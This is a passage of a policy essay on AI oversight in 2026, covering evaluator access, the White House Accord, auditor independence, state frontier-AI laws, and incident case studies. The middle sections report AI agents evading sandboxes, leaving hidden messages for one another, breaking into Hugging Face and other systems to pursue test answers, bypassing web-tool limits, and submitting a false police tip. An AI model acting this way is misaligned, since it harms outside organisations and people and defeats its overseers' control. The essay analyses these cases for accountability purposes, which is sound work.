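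An invited reviewer may also be unable to make sure that a company fixes a problem. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. A conventional auditor would normally return to check that the repairs worked.

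Reviewers also don't always examine the company's choice of evidence. In its updated review of the February report, METR noted that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. By November, METR was at least describing what was missing.

Invited reviews are still useful. METR learned far more in eleven weeks than researchers had learned from years of published documents. But the companies most willing to invite reviewers are probably not the ones that most need reviewing, since a company with something serious to hide can refuse a review or limit it to other subjects.

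### The White House Accord

Six companies have now promised to bring in outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord has four main parts:

- internal controls on the risks of advanced AI
- an internal team responsible for safety
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

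Companies "should implement" these measures, which is weaker wording than "will" and much weaker than "must". Because the third item uses "or", a company could satisfy it by hiring an evaluator to test its models, without ever letting anyone examine its records or decisions. Anthropic cited the pledge in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), when it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". That goes well beyond testing, but the Accord does not require the other five companies to do the same.

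The Accord had no timetable at first. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to some dates:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor, an internal safety team and a roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

These dates will make the Accord easier to monitor, since anybody can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, so an auditor who starts work in January may have to check the company's controls against standards the company wrote for itself. Choosing auditors first is defensible if they help write the minimum standards, although they would then be checking companies against their own work.

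There is also no deadline for finishing an audit. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then wait a year before giving the auditor anything to read. An audit that began on 1 January and took as long as METR's would finish in the second half of March, so the companies could easily have agreed to report by the summer.

The Accord doesn't require the companies to publish the findings or submit them to the government, and it sets no penalty for ignoring the findings or never hiring an auditor. An auditor might discover that a company skipped half its promised tests and tell only the company. Under the simple rule from the economics of promises, the audit could raise the chance that someone detects a breach, but the expected sanction stays close to zero if only people at the company learn of it.

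The board committee might help with this, because directors can dismiss executives and may be liable to shareholders. But directors' main duty is to the company, and misuse would mostly harm other people. A short public summary of each audit would help more. It could list what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show and how many serious problems remained, without revealing how to get past a filter. Illinois law goes further than the Accord by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

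### What an auditor could certify

Until the minimum standards arrive, NIST AI 800-1 is one of the more detailed texts an auditor could use, because it suggests records for each practice. Suppose the auditor of the fraud company receives all of them. A useful certificate might include these statements:

- The company wrote its threat profiles before it began training.
- Five people attacked the scam filter for two weeks, and they agree with the company's summary of the results.
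- The company's records support its estimate that the filter and account checks stop 80% of the added frauds in testing.
- The estimated residual risk of 4 frauds a year was below the tolerance of 8 that the company had set in advance.

The auditor could check each of these against evidence that the company could not easily invent afterwards, such as dated files, payments to the testers and logs of their attacks. If the company had raised its tolerance from 3 to 8 when the results came in, the file history would probably show that too.

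The auditor couldn't certify that the company had "adequately managed" the risk, which the draft doesn't define, or that only 4 frauds would happen. Nobody can count future frauds the way a financial auditor counts the money in a bank account at the end of the year. The auditor could honestly certify that the company made its estimate carefully and acted on it, but not that the model is safe, although a press release might give that impression.

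Writing in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing for loss-of-control risk, because companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove and there is no settled way to measure it. Cotra would rather see outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can, which would help the industry work out its standards.

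This argument is persuasive for claims such as "our model is aligned", but less so when applied to everything a company does. Anthropic's statement that AI hadn't yet doubled the company's research speed was specific enough for METR to check and criticise. Auditors also don't need a science of loss of control to check whether two people must approve access to the weights. It makes sense to audit such controls now and treat the larger questions as research, provided that nobody presents a clean audit of the controls as an answer to those questions.

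Less than two months after Cotra published the essay in September, METR published an assessment in which the company had redacted most of the key evidence. Even an evaluator whose staff argue for openness may have to accept much less openness in return for access.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The obvious objection to the Accord is that each company picks its own auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes tough questions can look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

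Financial auditors have long faced this conflict, with mixed results. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, put those companies' independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work.

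Companies still pay their auditors, and the problem persists. In its 2023 inspections, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46% of the audits it examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates the problem, because the inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits and a weak audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Investors still use audited accounts because auditors work to detailed standards and can be sued or barred from the profession if they ignore them. The AI companies have copied the board committee and the practice of paying their own auditors, but nobody inspects AI auditors and there is no agreed standard for their work.

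METR avoids part of the conflict by taking no payment from Anthropic, although Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models for the assessment. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It depends on AI companies mainly for access, since an evaluator without it has little to evaluate. METR itself noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access.

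Job offers from AI companies are another source of pressure on evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure was the right response, but few people can do this work, and many of them could earn far more at the companies they examine. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses a similar problem by requiring senior audit staff to wait a year before taking certain top finance jobs at a client. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

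Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet most of that standard. It is less clear whether Accenture, which Anthropic also lists as an evaluator, meets it. The consulting firm has a separate commercial partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, which resembles the mixture of auditing and other work that caused trouble at Enron. Accenture's evaluations may still be unbiased, but a company that wanted to reassure the public would choose another evaluator.

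The best-tested remedy comes from the pollution experiment in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. For AI, the six signatories could pay into a fund, and a body they don't control could choose each company's auditor. Random assignment would be difficult at first, since only a handful of organisations have the skills and some would have conflicts of interest with several companies. It would be more practical to repeat part of the work by having a second evaluator review the same redacted evidence, under the same confidentiality rules, and report whether it agreed with the first.

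Access would also be more valuable if evaluators repeated each other's work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. If it received the data behind METR's estimate and independently reached a figure near 2, the public would have a much better reason to believe the estimate, even if Anthropic lifted none of the redactions.

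## Incidents, missed promises and rewritten policies

Few AI companies have let reviewers see their records, so much of the evidence about how they behave comes from individual cases. The best-known cases of 2026 involve AI agents that acted outside the tests they were taking. Others involve companies that published safety reports late or rewrote their promises.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

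OpenAI's public promises hardly covered what went wrong in this case. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level, and the promises it made at the White House and in Seoul set no rules for containing agents during internal tests. Under its own rules, OpenAI ran test agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and in many tests it gave them no internet access and no way to contact one another.

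According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began to get around both restrictions in May 2026. They used a piece of shared software to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. In July, agents taking a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym looked for the answers elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained login credentials and some private data. Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset.

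| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the shared software, but agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
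| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face therefore told the public about the breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Hugging Face had worked out that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

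The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. Poor internal communication was part of the problem. One team had seen the message board in May, but the people who led the response in July didn't know about it or didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

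OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but it wasn't running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring already knowing about this incident. Still, it suggests OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion with a tool it largely had already.

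The test's design made things worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked *how* an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into another company's servers didn't raise their scores.

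The incident fits the description of a control incident in the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed. OpenAI had set a hacking task and reduced the usual safeguards, but it had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and a few declined to take part. An expert quoted by Scientific American objected to saying the agent had "gone rogue", since OpenAI had asked it to do something and it cheated to get it done. This is a fair point about motive.

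OpenAI responded by locking away the weights of the research model, pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models intended for release, and moving staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, and a lawsuit followed. The US government's immediate reaction was milder. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident.

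### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that the sites belonged to the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. NIST, whose centre tests OpenAI's models, is part of the Commerce Department.

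The severity is hard to judge from the coverage. According to Moon's headline, the agents infiltrated the sites. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*, was more cautious, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) described interactions "in unexpected ways". That last description could cover both an agent that reads a public page too often and one that breaks into a database.

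OpenAI made the disclosure more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Its chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of the agents' internet use. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems.

### Claude's break-ins and the false police tip

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. This schedule is useful for tracking long-term risks but much too slow for notifying people that an AI agent has been in their computer systems.

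On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the targets were real.

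The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The fourth case had gone unnoticed for at least six months, and might have remained unnoticed if no outsider had been due to see the files. Outside review has this benefit regardless of the reviewer's skill, because a company looks harder at its records when somebody else is about to read them.

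In the next case, UK AISI, a government tester, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI deserves credit for publishing its report, on 4 August, because the failure was partly its own. It no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. Anthropic's assessment followed on 23 October.

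On 9 October, Anthropic reported a batch of less serious actions on real websites. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company describes four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- reaching data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's own web tool

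Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Whoever wrote them evidently hadn't considered that a harmless-looking form could waste a detective's time or upset a victim's family.

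Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police department called the "two-month delay" in detection and reporting unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents quickly after discovery would have shortened it by nine days at most. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to check its logs sooner.

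Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic called them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic drew public criticism for an incident that it could almost certainly have kept quiet. The criticism was justified, but a less open company might conclude that it is better not to look for such incidents.

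Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing Claude's training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. This addresses the delay, at least for escapes. It might not have caught the police tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the web and broke no technical barrier.

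### Gemini 2.5 Pro and other late safety reports

Google's promises about safety reports were much clearer than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had promised about test agents. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on significant new models and their safety tests. In Seoul, it agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out the omission on 9 April. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name them.

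On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word. TIME reported that the signatories included former defence secretary Des Browne. The letter calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (PauseAI, 2025). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release.

Google explained that the model was still a preview. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series is generally available. This is partly reasonable, because a company may still be changing a preview and would then have to repeat its tests. But anyone could already use the model, and neither the White House text nor the Seoul text makes an exception for previews. If they did, a company could delay its safety report for as long as it kept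 calling the model a preview.

The parliamentarians' complaints vary in strength. Google had promised to consider outside evaluators before release only "as appropriate", so it could argue that it didn't need UK AISI's help. The promise to explain who was involved leaves less room for such an argument. Google could have kept it by writing that no government had tested the model before release. Instead, according to the letter, it refused to tell journalists whether agencies such as UK AISI had taken part. This is one of the clearest breaches of a voluntary commitment on record, and Fortune (2025) reported no penalty beyond the letter.

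OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The White House promise covered only "significant" releases, so this may have been within the rules, but OpenAI itself decided what counted as significant. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card. Within days, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They had a competitive interest in doing so, but anyone could check that the card was missing. xAI published one about six weeks after the release.

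### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and adds an exception for cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In those cases, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements".

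OpenAI's reasoning for an adjustment rests on marginal risk, and it attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a more protective level".

The drawback is again that the least careful company influences everyone else's standards. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. The public admission is the most useful part, because outsiders could at least see when OpenAI invoked the exception and ask for its evidence.

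Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the new framework also no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions of a model in the same way, and that OpenAI had left this out of its published list of changes. This was a small example of the poorly announced changes Zhu later found across the industry.

### Anthropic drops its unconditional pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did, but the October 2024 version had an exception much like OpenAI's.

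The version that took effect in February 2026 goes much further. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest measures in the second group. Anthropic now plans to delay a dangerous model mainly if it believes it has a "significant lead" over its competitors. In exchange, it promised more openness, including regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

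Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company pauses, a careless one that keeps going ends up with the best model. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

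Kaplan's argument is reasonable as a prediction about what one company can achieve. But a pause that applies only to the leader is very hard for outsiders to enforce, because three companies might each honestly believe that another is slightly ahead, and then none would have to stop. The new wording is also in tension with the Seoul pledge not to develop a model at all if its risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds, since that pledge has no exception for companies that are behind. Companies may revise their approach under the pledge if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons.

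OpenAI paused important training runs that summer after the Hugging Face break-in, at what it called a significant cost. Anthropic had concluded that year that pausing alone made little sense. OpenAI's pause was partial, and the company chose its length, but it shows that a leading company can slow down without knowing that its rivals will do the same, at least when it has just had a serious scare.

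### The threshold that Anthropic declared it had met

Anthropic kept some thresholds in the new policy. One applies if Anthropic observes or expects a large enough AI-driven speed-up in progress. In November 2026, the company declared that it had met this threshold, based on the speed-up it expected.

METR's review had found it plausible that the threshold was crossed nearly four months before the announcement. By relying on expectations, Anthropic declared the threshold met without conceding that it should have done so earlier.

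On a more favourable reading, the option to act on a forecast is a good feature of the policy, and Anthropic used it. A company that waits for firm measurements of a speed-up will declare it late. But outsiders can't test a forecast based on unreleased models and private data. If Anthropic had expected slower progress, it could have said nothing, and only a reviewer with access like METR's would have had the evidence to disagree.

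### Who found out, and what governments did

| Case | Who made it public | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | White House monitored it |
| OpenAI agents on government sites | OpenAI | None reported |
| Four Claude break-ins | Anthropic | None reported |
| Mythos 5 in UK tests | UK AISI | UK AISI changed its own tests |
| Claude's actions on real sites | Anthropic | Police criticised the delay |
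| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report | Journalists | Letter from 60 parliamentarians |
| Grok 4's late report | Researchers at rival companies | None reported |

In three of the five cases about agents, the public learned of the problem from the company responsible. In a fourth, OpenAI identified itself after the victim disclosed the attack. Outsiders exposed both late reports. The difference arises because anyone can see that a document is missing, while the evidence of what an agent did is mostly in the developer's logs.

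By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have fined a company or restricted its models over any of these cases. That does not settle whether some of them also broke a statute. The companies did face consequences, such as delayed training, lawsuits and bad publicity, but OpenAI imposed the largest ones on itself.

There was also little overlap between the incidents that caused harm and those that broke promises. The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious event on the list, but it is hard to identify a public commitment that OpenAI violated. Google's silence about outside testers broke a fairly specific promise but did no known damage. A government that punished only broken promises would have penalised Google but not OpenAI.

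### Why the cases don't give a rate

A percentage calculated from these cases would mean little, because it would depend heavily on which transcripts were counted and what the model could do in them. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After its second search, the count was four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second search covered many transcripts in which Claude probably had no chance to break into anything, so the lower rate isn't evidence that Claude became safer. UK AISI saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, more than one in five, but it had given a very capable model a hacking task and an open internet connection.

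The number of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and finds nine of them, while another has 50 and finds five. If both publish everything they find, the second company looks almost twice as safe. All the agent cases in the table involve OpenAI or Anthropic models. Their agents might misbehave more often, or other developers might not have searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, or might not have published what they found.

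Outsiders could measure how often safety reports are late, because the release dates of models and the dates of model cards are public. A researcher could list every major model released since the Seoul summit and count how many had a safety report on the first day. The researcher would have to decide which models count as major and how to treat previews, but wouldn't need the companies' permission. Only someone with access to the logs could produce a comparable figure for the behaviour of agents inside a company.

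## Laws that bind companies to their own safety frameworks

Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late and faced no penalty, because the promises it had made at the White House and in Seoul set no penalty for breaking them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that could make a similar lapse illegal.

Under all three laws, a large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state requires the company to follow it. The state can seek a civil penalty if the company breaks the framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. For example, no statute requires a red team to attack a model's filter for biological questions after every change, but if a company's framework promises these tests, skipping one breaks the law.

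Under this approach, legislators don't have to decide which safeguards work. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. SB 53 followed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

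### Which models and risks California covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Biden's 2023 order used the same compute threshold, which can miss dangerous models trained with much less compute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer could verify that a model is covered. That is difficult now because companies often keep their training compute secret.

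The law deals only with catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber-attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
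- evade the control of its developer or user

The entry on cyber-attacks appears to cover only attacks that a model carries out without human supervision. On that reading, if a criminal gang directs a model step by step and shuts down a chain of hospitals, the attack falls outside the definition however much damage it does. NIST AI 800-1 is mainly about attackers like these. SB 53 also covers loss of control, which the NIST draft leaves out.

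California also handles the moving baseline better than NIST did. The law excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't argue that its advice on weapons adds no risk because a competitor's model already gives the same advice. If the same rule applied to the fraud example, the second company would have to count 30 added cases instead of 10.

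### What companies have to publish and report

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking models against them
3. applying mitigations based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
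5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The first item could give voluntary guidance some legal force. If a company wrote in its framework that it follows the red-teaming advice in NIST AI 800-1, it would have to follow that advice. The company could avoid that obligation by describing its use of standards in general terms.

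Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These rules would have settled most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the model was above the compute threshold. Deploying a model means making it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calling a public release a preview probably wouldn't qualify it for that exception, and Google would have had to disclose whether outsiders had tested the model.

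Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which mostly helps the state's attorney general, who could ask for it in an investigation.

California's rules on incidents are weaker. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes. A company apparently doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been harmed.

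One entry in the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It isn't clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious agent incident of 2026, qualifies, so the law may not have required a report on it. OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, but OpenAI could argue that they exploited a flaw in shared software without deceiving anyone.

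Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature an annual report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. Outsiders will be able to see roughly how many incidents there were, but probably not which companies had them.

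### Penalties, whistleblowers and the right to sue

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that counts as large. In the earlier example, a company saved $5 million by skipping a round of tests, so a single penalty wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would match the saving only if the company faced the maximum penalty for each of ten violations. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations when a company skips the same test ten times.

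The act sets civil penalties only for large developers, though a smaller company with a frontier model must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A customer, a competitor or a watchdog group that finds a breach can pass on the evidence and hope that the attorney general acts. This protects companies from many weak lawsuits, but it makes enforcement depend on the priorities and budget of one elected official.

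Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if their company punishes them for raising concerns. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

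These provisions may improve compliance more than the penalty does, because employees are often the first to notice a skipped test. However, the new protection doesn't cover leaks to journalists, and an engineer in another department who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions and structure, but both added something.

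| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
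| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also adopted California's revenue test for defining large developers, replacing a test based on computing power. The original penalties would have been large enough to deter the company in the example if the chance of detection was above 50%. New York's act lacks whistleblower provisions like California's, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

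New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules for frontier developers, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has no office with equivalent power over frameworks. New York's office may be able to require developers to state in their frameworks who tests a model and for how long, without new legislation.

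On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*), so its publication rules go well beyond the White House Accord. After several groups, including Anthropic, raised concerns, legislators postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

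A compliance audit can show that a company carried out the test in its framework, but the test may be poor. The law firm Cooley (2026) is therefore probably too optimistic in seeing the audits as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. Certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness and no measurable effect, but Illinois has the advantage that its attorney general can seek a penalty if an audit uncovers a breach.

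Illinois's requirement also depends on competent auditors. California took a first step towards vetting them in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the laws set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. If these systems work, Illinois companies could hire the evaluators and auditors that California has vetted.

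State regulators may also turn some federal guidance into binding rules. California can designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's standards, but failing to follow it then violates SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois has a similar process that also covers risk mitigation and audits. NIST AI 800-1 would not currently qualify on incident reporting because it sets no deadline for reports.

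### Vague promises and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

One objection to all three laws is that they give companies an incentive to promise less. Suppose one company's framework commits it to two weeks of red-teaming by five people before each release, while another's commits it to "appropriate testing". If both test for three days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, so the first has a reason to remove the numbers from its framework.

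The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul signatories, raised the first well-known allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, and the dispute was over this kind of wording. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that the group thought this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

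A court might well accept OpenAI's reading, even though OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence. Judges in contract disputes often interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, although it tells courts to interpret the act itself liberally. But The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific, and nobody could have made it against a company that promised "appropriate" safeguards.

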